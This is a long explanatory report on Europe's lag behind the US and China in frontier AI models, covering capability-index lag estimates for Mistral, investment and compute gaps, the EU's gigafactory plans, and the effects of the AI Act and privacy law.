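# How far behind the US and China is Europe in frontier AI, and can it catch up?

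## How far behind are Europe's best AI models?

Only one European company, Mistral AI of Paris, still trains large general-purpose AI models near the level of the best freely downloadable Chinese ones, and no European company matches the leading American laboratories. In April 2026, Mistral's newest model was about 16 months behind the United States and about nine months behind China on the most useful common scale. Mistral has since narrowed the gap with a much stronger model, Mistral Large 4. It is hard to say by how many months, but Large 4 scores 26 on one independent index, compared with 57 for a leading American model.

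A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. Today's frontier models are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, which can write text and code, read images and work through long tasks on their own. A frontier lab trains such models itself rather than only building on those of other developers. The main American frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM).

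Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. A closed model is available only through its owner. Mistral and most of the Chinese labs publish weights, while the leading American labs mostly sell access. This matters to a European government or bank because it can keep running a downloaded model whatever the developer, or the developer's government, later decides.

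Training also takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

### From test scores to months

Researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Any single benchmark is a poor yardstick over several years, because it starts out too hard for every model and ends up too easy for the good ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes, gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

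expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch can estimate all these numbers together because many models have results on the same tests. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) has 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) has 150. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and a ten-point difference should represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale.

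Two methods convert a gap in points into a gap in time. One divides the gap by the frontier's usual rate of progress. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The earlier, non-reasoning models advanced by 6 points a year. The other method counts the months since an American model first reached the same score.

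Mistral Medium 3.5, the latest Mistral model in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, came out on 28 April and scored 142.5.

- By division: the best American model at the time, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 161.7. The gap is 19.2 points, and 19.2 / 14 is 1.37 years, or about 16 and a half months.
- By counting: OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 on 17 December 2024, a little over 16 months earlier.

The two methods agree here because the lag is long enough for the frontier's jumps to average out. They give different results over shorter lags. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months, but dividing 8 points by the frontier's rate of progress would give a lag of nearly seven months.

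Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how this happens. It scored 151.0 on 20 April 2026, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier, so counting gives a lag of five months. Dividing its distance from the best American model that day by the average pace of 14 points a year gives six and a half months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which raised the result of the division to nine months but hardly changed the count. The frontier had been rising at about 20 points a year since November, so dividing by 14 overstated the lag. Gemini 3 Pro had also scored two points above 151, which shortens the count. Counting seems the better guide to when the US could already do something, and division to how long a follower would need to catch up at the normal pace.

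For comparison with Europe, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States. Those findings use data through December 2025. In Epoch's September 2026 scores, China's Kimi K3, which came out in July, reached 157.3, a little over four months after GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level. That gap was about as small as China's has ever been, but by early September the top score in Epoch AI's *Models* database had risen to 166, and OpenAI and Anthropic held all ten of the highest places.

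Mistral went the other way. Counting in the same manner for its larger releases gives this history:

| Mistral model | Released | ECI | First US model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | February 2024 | 121.0 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 11 months |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 3.5 months |
| Large 2 (update) | November 2024 | 128.8 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 6 months |
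| Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 8 months |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16 months |

The 2024 rows are not very reliable because the frontier was moving slowly then, so an error of a few points in a score shifts the lag by many months. The last two rows are more reliable. Medium 3's lag is eight months anywhere within its score's 90% confidence interval, and Medium 3.5's ranges from 12 months at the top of its interval to 16 at the bottom. The lag behind China also grew. Medium 3 came out three and a half months after a Chinese model had reached its level, and Medium 3.5 came out nine months after.

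Mistral may be further behind than these lags suggest. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than closed labs do.

At the end of 2025, European policy debates could draw on a lower estimate. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025), published by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put European companies 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese models. The report reviews about 300 English-language documents, which the team gathered between July and November 2025, and contains no new tests. The range comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and concerns one model, Mistral's Magistral Medium. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, that model scored 75.3%, against 85.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude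 Opus 4.1.

The estimate looks right for its date, since Medium 3 was eight months behind the US on the ECI in the same period. By April 2026 the gap to the American frontier had roughly doubled, so the estimate was out of date.

### What Mistral Large 4 changed

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, too late for Epoch's September data. The best independent evidence on the model is therefore the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test results whose scores can't be converted into a lag in months. Version 5 has nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the total (Raschka, 2026).

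Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page gives Large 4 a score of 26 on version 5.0.1 of the index, at the model's highest reasoning setting. Medium 3.5 scores 5, so Mistral has made a very large improvement in six months. OpenAI's September model scores 57 on the same nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, which puts it 31 points ahead of Large 4. The gap to the best American model is, if anything, larger, because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

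The evidence on how Large 4 stands against Chinese models is a ranking. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that it came tenth of 23 models in the comparison, and that Mistral's own model card places it behind the leading Chinese open models and ahead of every Western open model.

The Chinese models' scores from older versions of the index can't be compared with Mistral's 26, because the tests have become harder. Claude Opus 5 had 63 points in August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but 51 on version 4.3. On that version, Artificial Analysis gave 53 to both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 42 to GLM-5.3 Flash, which was only the third-best open-weight model. The best Chinese models were thus less than 11 points behind the best US models.

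Mistral's own account is rosier, and parts of it hold up better than others. At the preview Mistral described Large 4 as "competitive with the strongest open-source models globally" and well ahead of any open-weight model from the US or Europe. The second half of that agrees with the outside rankings. With the release of the weights, Mistral went further and called it the best open-weight model for coding. The published margins are thin:

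| Test | Large 4 | Best Chinese open model shown |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code quality) | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) |

Large 4 can fairly be said to tie with the best Chinese models in coding, which is an achievement for Mistral. The cybersecurity claim is weaker. Mistral's summary puts Large 4 ahead of other open-weight models on defensive security benchmarks, but two Chinese models score higher in Mistral's own chart. Large 4 also has the highest score of any model, 82%, on a test of reproducing and then patching a real software flaw. However, Maier points out that this result partly measures refusal policy, since several leading closed models score near zero because they refuse the task.

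Mistral also cites blind comparisons by professional graders at the data company Surge AI. The graders preferred Large 4's code to that of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64% of cases, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78%. On *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's harder benchmark of tax work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 10.8% of attempts to a high standard, GLM-5.3 completed 0.4%, and Kimi K3 and Large 4 completed none. The benchmark separates the American leaders from the open models, but the open models' scores are too close to zero to rank them against each other.

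The Intelligence Index probably understates Mistral Large 4's ability in languages other than English. The index's tests are mostly in English, according to Raschka, while Mistral trained the model on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU. A ministry working in Estonian or Portuguese might find the model closer to its rivals than the 26-point gap suggests.

A comparison with Kimi K3, one of the Chinese models that Large 4 trails overall, still gives a rough minimum for the lag in months. An American model passed Kimi K3's ECI score in March 2026, seven months before the Large 4 preview. If Large 4 is somewhat below Kimi K3 in general capability, it is more than seven months behind the US, and the lag could plausibly be back in the upper part of the 6-to-12-month range. This estimate combines two indexes, so it should carry little weight until Epoch scores Large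 4. The gap grew between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, then shrank in October, and there is no good evidence that it is now smaller than when the RAND Europe report appeared.

### Counting models

Another common measure is the number of notable models each region produces. Citing Stanford University's AI Index, Negele and colleagues give 40 for the United States in 2024, 15 for China and three for Europe, leaving out Google DeepMind. The underlying list comes from Epoch AI, which counts a model as notable if it improves on the best result on a recognised benchmark or has more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or significant use.

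The count is a useful sign of how many teams in a region can do this work at all, and three is a worrying number. But it is a poor measure of distance from the frontier, because a small specialised model counts as much as the most capable system in the world, and a region with one lab at the very top would score one. The count also doesn't show how the gap changes over time, such as Mistral coming closest to the frontier on the ECI in 2024.

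### Who counts as European

The finding that every frontier model is American depends on how Google DeepMind is classified. The lab has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. If it counts as British, Europe has twice had the best model in the world on the ECI, with Gemini 2.5 Pro for about two weeks in spring 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro for about three weeks that autumn. Epoch AI labels the lab both American and British in its country data from the end of 2025, but only American in its 2026 data on open models.

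Whether to call DeepMind European or American depends on the purpose. It is good evidence that world-class researchers will live and work in Europe. But it does not help Europe achieve digital sovereignty, the ability to keep using a technology without another state's or company's permission, because its American owner decides who gets the models and must follow American law.

The UK's claim to be Europe's frontier AI hub is similarly uneven, but it is strong in government expertise. The AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, has wide access to the leading American systems before most outsiders understand them, and ministers pledged it a further £240 million in 2025. Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 people at the institute and its parent department work on AI policy and on tracking the frontier. The EU's AI Office covers a far larger territory but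 started with €46 million, less than half the institute's budget. However, the office has legal powers over AI companies that the institute lacks.

The claim is weak when it comes to making models. Apart from DeepMind, the only London developer in Epoch AI's score table is Stability AI, with a model from July 2023 that scored well below GPT-4. The government's Sovereign AI Unit, which exists to change this, had up to £500 million as of late 2025. The UK's technology agreement with the US, signed that year, involves £31 billion of investment in British AI infrastructure, about 60 times as much. Data centres on that scale would bring computing capacity and jobs to Britain and might keep researchers there, but they would not by themselves give it a frontier model under British control. France is ahead of Britain in this respect because it has Mistral.

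## Are money and computing power the main cause, and will the EU's plans supply them?

Money and computing power explain much of why Europe is behind the American labs, but they explain less well why it is behind the Chinese ones, because China's recorded private investment in AI is smaller than Europe's. The EU plans seven very large data centres that would more than double its AI computing power, but they won't open before mid-2028. Their whole budget is less than four American companies plan to spend in three weeks of 2026.

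Debates about the causes usually start from Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, argued that Europe had largely missed the gains from the internet and risked doing the same with AI. He said its companies struggled to find large investors as they grew, paid far more for energy than American rivals and faced 27 partly separate national markets. He also criticized regulation. His proposals included joining up Europe's capital markets, lowering energy costs and giving AI developers more time on public supercomputers. He estimated that the whole economy needed an extra €750–800 billion of investment a year.

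The EU has carried out between a sixth and a third of this programme, depending on the count. The European Policy Innovation Council divides it into 383 recommendations. By July 2026 the EU had fully implemented 15.7% of them and at least partly implemented 41.3%, according to Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026). The share fully implemented had risen by only 0.6 percentage points in six months. *EU falls short on Draghi reform agenda, new report shows* (Vasques, 2026) gives a different count of 26%, with 25% for defence, space and AI. The French think tank Institut Montaigne, which counts more than 550 recommendations, put the figure at 30% in the spring.

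The totals matter less for AI than how they break down by area. Díez Catalán's post on the Bank of Spain's blog, *The Draghi report, two years on*, finds that implementation of the report's proposals is barely above 1% for energy but nearly 40% for critical raw materials. More than half of the proposals need no new public investment. Díez Catalán concludes that in most areas the main obstacle is getting 27 governments to agree.

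### How much money Europe's AI companies get

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these figures for private investment in AI companies in 2025:

| Region | Total | Change since 2024 | Generative AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | +160% | $163.6 billion |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | +7% | $3.2 billion |
| China | $12.4 billion | +32% | $1.5 billion |

Europe is furthest behind in funding for generative AI, the category that includes frontier models, with about a fiftieth of the American total. A few very large deals account for much of the difference. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in March 2025, nearly twice what all of Europe's AI companies raised that year.

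The pattern is similar for venture capital, which is investment in young companies with high growth potential. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the EU's share of the world total at 6%, or $15.8 billion, against 75% for the United States and 5% each for China and the UK. The OECD and Stanford use different databases and definitions, and their totals for the UK are far apart ($13.8 billion and $5.9 billion), so small differences are unreliable, but the American lead is large in both.

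The shortage is worst in growth-stage capital, the large later investments that turn a start-up into a big company. In *AI power play*, Batista Cabanas and Heinz report that European AI start-ups raise about $8.5 million in their first funding round, against $13 million in the US. But American venture firms manage about six times as much money as European ones, $270 billion against $44 billion. European founders can therefore get started, but they find far fewer investors able to fund later rounds. Negele and colleagues cite Draghi's finding that 30% of Europe's "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion, moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the US.

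Small pension funds are one reason for the shortage. Pension funds can wait years for a return, which suits risky companies, but many European countries pay pensions mainly out of current contributions, which leaves little to invest. EU pension assets came to about 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the US and 100% in the UK. In a speech quoted in DW's *AI* (2026), Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, put household savings at about €12 trillion and complained that most of it goes into property and government bonds.

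National borders make the remaining pool harder to use. Only about 18% of European venture capital crosses a border, says Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network, so a founder in Lisbon or Bucharest has much less to draw on than one in Paris. Marlene Schörner, who researches financial markets at the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, points to bankruptcy law, because how much investors can recover from a failed company varies by member state. The Commission's Savings and Investment Union is supposed to fix this, but Schörner describes it as essentially a new name for the Capital Markets Union, which governments resisted for years because they didn't want to give up control of their financial markets. The lack of progress on the Draghi proposals on financing is harder to excuse because, by Díez Catalán's count, none of them requires new public investment.

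Keeping European venture money at home would not be enough, though. EU investors put $14.5 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025, according to the OECD, which is little more than a third of what OpenAI raised in one round.

### Why China is ahead with less recorded investment

Private investment alone doesn't explain why Europe is behind China. Europe recorded 1.7 times as much as China in 2025, and about twice as much in generative AI, yet the best Chinese models are clearly better than Mistral's. The Next Web (2026) notes that the US spends 23 times as much as China but leads on model performance by less than three percentage points. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a larger American lead, seven months on average, but even that is small for such a difference in spending.

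Part of the answer is that the figures leave out a lot of Chinese money. Stanford HAI warns that they exclude government guidance funds, which are state-run investment funds that put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than all the private AI investment China has recorded since 2013. But spread evenly over those 24 years, it comes to under $8 billion a year, which would raise China's 2025 total only to about Europe's level. The funds probably spent more in later years, but the estimate covers AI companies of every kind and doesn't show how much reached model developers.

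The larger omission may be companies' internal spending. Alibaba can pay for its Qwen models out of its own revenue, and DeepSeek started with money from its founder's hedge fund, so neither needs a venture round. The OECD warns that its data, too, omit internal investment by companies and governments. Europe also has such spending, so the omission alone doesn't show that China's total is higher.

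Lack of money is still a good explanation for why Mistral can't match OpenAI, but it doesn't explain as well why Europe has only one lab in this class while China has several. Europe could probably have afforded what Chinese labs spent to get close to the frontier, but it had no one willing to put billions into a few model developers early and keep funding them.

### Chips, electricity and waiting times

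The EU has nearly 5% of the world's AI computing power, against about 75% for the US and 14% for China, according to Negele and colleagues. These figures count machines by location, so an American company's data centre in Ireland counts as European. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives almost identical shares but describes them as the compute that each region controls. But the European-owned share is probably below 5%, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 65% of the European cloud market and EU-based providers less than 20%. The underlying data also cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers and over-represent government machines relative to private ones.

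Digital sovereignty depends on who owns the computing power. But a lab that only wants to train a model can rent chips in another country if it has the money and the supplier has spare capacity. Such a lab's disadvantage in computing power is mostly due to a lack of capital, at least until chips run short and American cloud companies have to choose which customers to serve first.

Expensive electricity raises the cost of running data centres in Europe. Industrial electricity in the EU cost 158% more than in the US in 2023. A Commission report from June 2026 found that it can still cost two or three times the American and Chinese price, according to the Associated Press's *EU's 10-billion-euro push for AI gigafactories aims to close tech gap* (2026). If an advanced chip and its cooling draw 2 kilowatts, and European power costs 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour, the extra cost is roughly €1,750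 a year, or nearly €9,000 over five years. That is about a fifth of what the EU's planned sites would cost to build, which is about €43,000 per chip. This is a real handicap, but a determined investor could bear it.

Delays are probably a bigger problem. Approval for a new European data centre takes about 48 months on average, long enough for several generations of models to be released and replaced. Getting a grid connection takes years, sometimes a decade, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The same think tank cites a McKinsey estimate that European data centres will need 35 gigawatts by 2030, up from 10 in 2024. It proposes special zones for computing, some on old fossil-fuel sites that already have strong grid connections.

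The EU runs its computing effort through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating states that buys and operates public supercomputers. Nineteen "AI factories" attached to these machines give researchers and companies computing time and support. They are useful for scientific work and for training smaller or specialised models, but Batista Cabanas and Heinz point out that even Europe's most powerful supercomputers suit traditional scientific computing better than large-scale AI training.

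Size is another limit. The EU's planned sites of 100,000 chips would be about four times as powerful as its largest data centres today, which suggests roughly 25,000 modern chips in each of the latter. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 25,000 of them could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about 23 days:

2 × 10²⁵ / (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2 million seconds

That would be respectable for a public machine, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and many projects have to share a public supercomputer. The cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

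Experts who advised the Commission's AI Office put the same constraints first. Its forum of over 100 people from AI companies, investors, universities and governments met in April 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), they ranked computing infrastructure and the energy to power it as the most urgent priorities for the next two years, ahead of growth-stage capital, legal certainty about training data and researchers' willingness to stay. Some members would gain from public spending on compute, but the ranking fits the evidence on permits and grids. The experts also stressed that private investment drives frontier AI everywhere, so governments should first remove the barriers to it.

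### What the EU has promised

The EU has two overlapping programmes. InvestAI, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched in February 2025, is supposed to "mobilise" €200 billion. The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April and aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. US capacity may triple between 2023 and 2027, so the gap might be as wide as before even if the EU meets its target.

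InvestAI's €200 billion is best read as a target for what others might invest, because little of it is new public money. Communications of the ACM's *Can EU’s €200B ‘InvestAI’ Initiative Close Europe’s AI Gap* traces €150 billion of it to a pledge by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of about 70 companies led by the American venture firm General Catalyst. Asked for details, a spokeswoman said only that "the key capital allocators stand ready to activate €150 billion". The other €50 billion is public money, but the Commission said at the launch that its initial contribution would come from existing EU programmes.

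The most concrete part of the EU's plans is the AI gigafactories, publicly supported data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The first plan was for four, but on 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven, at a total cost of about €30 billion. It hopes that €10 billion from the EU and member states will attract €20 billion from private investors. Alina Maria Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the chips will still come from America.

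Under the terms of the call, governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but they will not pay for construction, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Private companies must therefore finance the building up front. The EU's purchases can't exceed the equivalent of 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating states must at least match them. If the EU buys up to its limit and the states only match it, the guaranteed purchases are worth about a third of the equipment's cost, though states may commit more. The EU has committed €1 billion so far. Another €4 billion depends on its budget for the years after 2027, which the member states have yet to adopt.

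Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories have been slow to come. In 2025 EuroHPC received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries, which von der Leyen called an overwhelming response. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* reports a longer delay, from 12 November to 4 February 2027. The dates may refer to different steps. Chen (2026), in *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会*, cites a Politico report that officials had postponed the process twice, most recently to give member states time to complete budget procedures and submit financial commitments.

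The sites should be running by mid-2028, according to *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Andrei Stan, 2026). Bids arrive in February 2027, so the winners would have less than a year and a half to get them running. That looks unrealistic for any site that doesn't already have its permits and grid connection.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest $650 billion in data centres in 2026 alone, in a Bloomberg estimate that DW cites. The comparison with the EU's programme is stark:

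| | Seven EU gigafactories | Four US companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $34 billion over several years | $650 billion in one year |
| Chips | At least 700,000 | About 13 million at the same cost per chip |
| Opening | Mid-2028, if on time | New capacity throughout the year |

The 13 million is only an illustration, since the companies build worldwide and not only for AI. The money comparison has worsened for Europe since that estimate. The companies' plans that Fortune listed in October total as much as $740 billion.

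### Who would use the gigafactories?

Sceptics worry that Europe is building large data centres before it has enough demand to fill them. A frontier lab needs a large part of a site for months at a time. Mistral is the only EU company that might want that much, and it is building its own data centres. Hospitals, banks and small AI companies mostly run or adapt existing models, and they can rent capacity in small amounts. On this view, without more labs or many more customers, expensive chips will stand idle while they lose value.

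Open Future, a think tank that works on public digital infrastructure, has a different concern, that the gigafactories could be full and profitable while doing little to reduce Europe's dependence on the large global technology companies they were meant to replace. The call lets those companies act as a site's main customers, and the services they run there may be exempt from the call's sovereignty conditions. European data-centre operators already like to lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because the contracts are large and safe.

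The Commission argues that supply has to come first. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, calls access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity". In its June report, the Commission argues that without more European capacity, businesses and public authorities will keep relying on American providers, with risks to their data and to continuity of service. Justin Hotard, Nokia's chief executive, supports the argument, warning that companies and developers will move to wherever the infrastructure exists. The call for bids also tries to address demand. Public purchases give each site a guaranteed income, and bidders must show evidence of customers, such as letters of intent or signed contracts. A site that starts with a few large customers needs a timetable for finding others in Europe.

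Idle sites seem the less likely failure because demand for computing is growing so fast. Open Future's worry is harder to answer, because the call permits that outcome. The lack of bids by October may mean that investors doubt the demand too, though the official explanation, that national budgets were unfinished, is also plausible.

### France, Dublin and the envoy's blueprint

France has the best starting position in the EU because its nuclear plants supply about two-thirds of its electricity and it usually has power to export. President Emmanuel Macron built the country's AI strategy on this advantage. At the Paris summit in February 2025, he announced €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure, presenting it as a French answer to Stargate, the American project to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The state power company, EDF, offered builders sites with existing grid connections,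 which addresses the worst bottleneck.

Most of the €109 billion was multi-year pledges from private and foreign investors. The United Arab Emirates promised the largest share, €30–50 billion. Completed projects are far smaller. The most relevant one for frontier AI is Mistral's data centre in the Paris area, which the Associated Press describes as one of the largest AI data centres in the EU so far. The strategy could well make France the main location for AI computing in Europe, but much of that capacity would be foreign-owned.

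At EU leaders' first dedicated discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026, von der Leyen said Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. Governments would have to find their share while also rearming. Xinhua cites a European Defence Agency forecast that EU members will spend €454 billion on defence in 2026, €36 billion more than in 2025.

On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI gave the Commission a blueprint that calls for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. The envoy says Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Even the longer deadline would fall at the end of May 2028, just before the first gigafactory is due to open. The blueprint also proposes raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030. If the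 EU starts from 5% and world capacity triples by then, the EU would need nine times its current computing power.

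## Do the AI Act and the loss of researchers hold Europe back?

The AI Act probably explains little of Europe's lag in frontier AI. Its duties for model makers began only in August 2025, the strictest apply to very few companies, and American labs have the same duties when they sell in the EU. Privacy law has had a clearer effect. The shortage of people who have trained large models is probably a bigger problem than either law, but it comes partly from the shortage of money and computing power.

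### What model makers must do

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI. It also covers general-purpose models, with two levels of duties that depend on how much computation went into training:

| | All general-purpose models | Models with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10²³ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | The same, plus assess and reduce serious risks |

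The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model above the higher threshold is as capable as the most advanced ones. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the trade site PPC Land. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that threshold, and Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* counts 33 worldwide by June 2025. The number is surely higher now because training runs keep growing, but Mistral is the only obvious candidate in the EU.

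These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The EU has since softened other parts of the Act. In June 2026 it adopted the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which postpones the rules for high-risk uses until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting job applications and scoring people for credit among the high-risk uses. The rules for general-purpose models stay in place, the law firm DLA Piper notes, so the delay mainly helps companies that apply AI in sensitive fields and does almost nothing for frontier labs.

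A wider omnibus would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and was still before the European Parliament in July 2026. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission promises savings of €5 billion by 2029. These savings would be shared among all businesses in the EU and add up to a little more than the cost of one AI gigafactory.

Alina Maria Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry finds the simplification too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. Repeated delays also leave companies unable to plan, since the rules might change again before they apply.

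### The case against the rules

On 15 October 2026, 59 founders, executives and scientists published *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (The54, 2026), an open letter to the EU's leaders. The signatories include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs, DeepL and Lovable, according to *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026).

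The first of their five demands is simplification. They want binding cuts across all EU digital law and a "28th regime", a common set of rules under which a company could incorporate once and operate in every member state. They also want all 27 countries to treat employee stock options alike, because start-ups pay people partly in shares. Much of this concerns company law, so repealing the AI Act would not address it.

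The direct cost of complying with the AI Act looks modest for a large developer. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (Song, 2026), an article on the high-risk rules, cites an estimate of €29,300 a year per system. A start-up with ten such systems would pay nearly €300,000 a year, which would hurt if it were living on a first funding round of $8.5 million but is trivial beside the cost of training a frontier model.

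The complaint about training data is stronger. Negele and colleagues describe three ways the GDPR makes training harder. A company that collected personal data for one service needs a new legal basis before it can train a model on that data. It must use as little personal data as possible, although models generally improve with more data. People can also demand that it erase their data, which is technically very hard once a model has been trained on it. Meta paused AI training in the EU in June 2024 after complaints from the Austrian privacy group NOYB and an intervention by the Irish regulator.

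American labs have had more freedom at home. The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and developers there have relied on a broad reading of "fair use" in copyright, which lawsuits are now testing. The text of China's privacy law resembles the GDPR, but the authorities are more lenient with domestic AI companies. European copyright rules may get stricter because the EU is reviewing them to protect authors, as Markeviciute (2026) notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

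The US administration has also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign up to its code for model makers (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). That objection is mainly about the burden on American exporters, who would want lighter rules whether or not the rules held back European developers.

### Why the Act is probably not the main cause

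The gap is older than the AI Act. GPT-4 came out more than two years before the Act's duties for model makers began in August 2025, and European start-ups were already moving to America for funding in the 2010s. Mistral's lag did double after the duties began, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them, and the American labs that pulled ahead had the same duties in the EU. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) puts lack of capital first among the causes of the gap.

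Britain is a useful comparison because the AI Act applies there only to companies that sell in the EU. Even so, no British developer except Google's DeepMind is close to the frontier. But Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, so the comparison can't rule out privacy law as a reason Europe is behind.

The rules can also put European labs at a disadvantage, even though foreign labs face the same ones. An American lab can launch at home and deal with European law months later, while a European lab has to deal with it from the start in its home market.

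### Which models reach Europe late

The best measurement of any effect is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked which releases reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

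Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, or about 41 and 26 releases. GovAI examined the causes of 68 cases, apparently counting a release twice if it was affected in both markets. It tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Privacy law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for training on personal data, and it affected models that handle images, audio or live video more often than text models. The UK has similar law, but the EU probably did worse because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

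The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But it covers only ten months of the Act's duties for model makers, and none of the period in which the Commission can enforce them.

The delays mattered less than one might think from the 11%. Meta was responsible for a good part of them, as it delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU. Europeans had to wait for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index only once, when Claude 3 Opus reached the EU's web users 71 days late, though software developers had access from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, no public release came late to either market.

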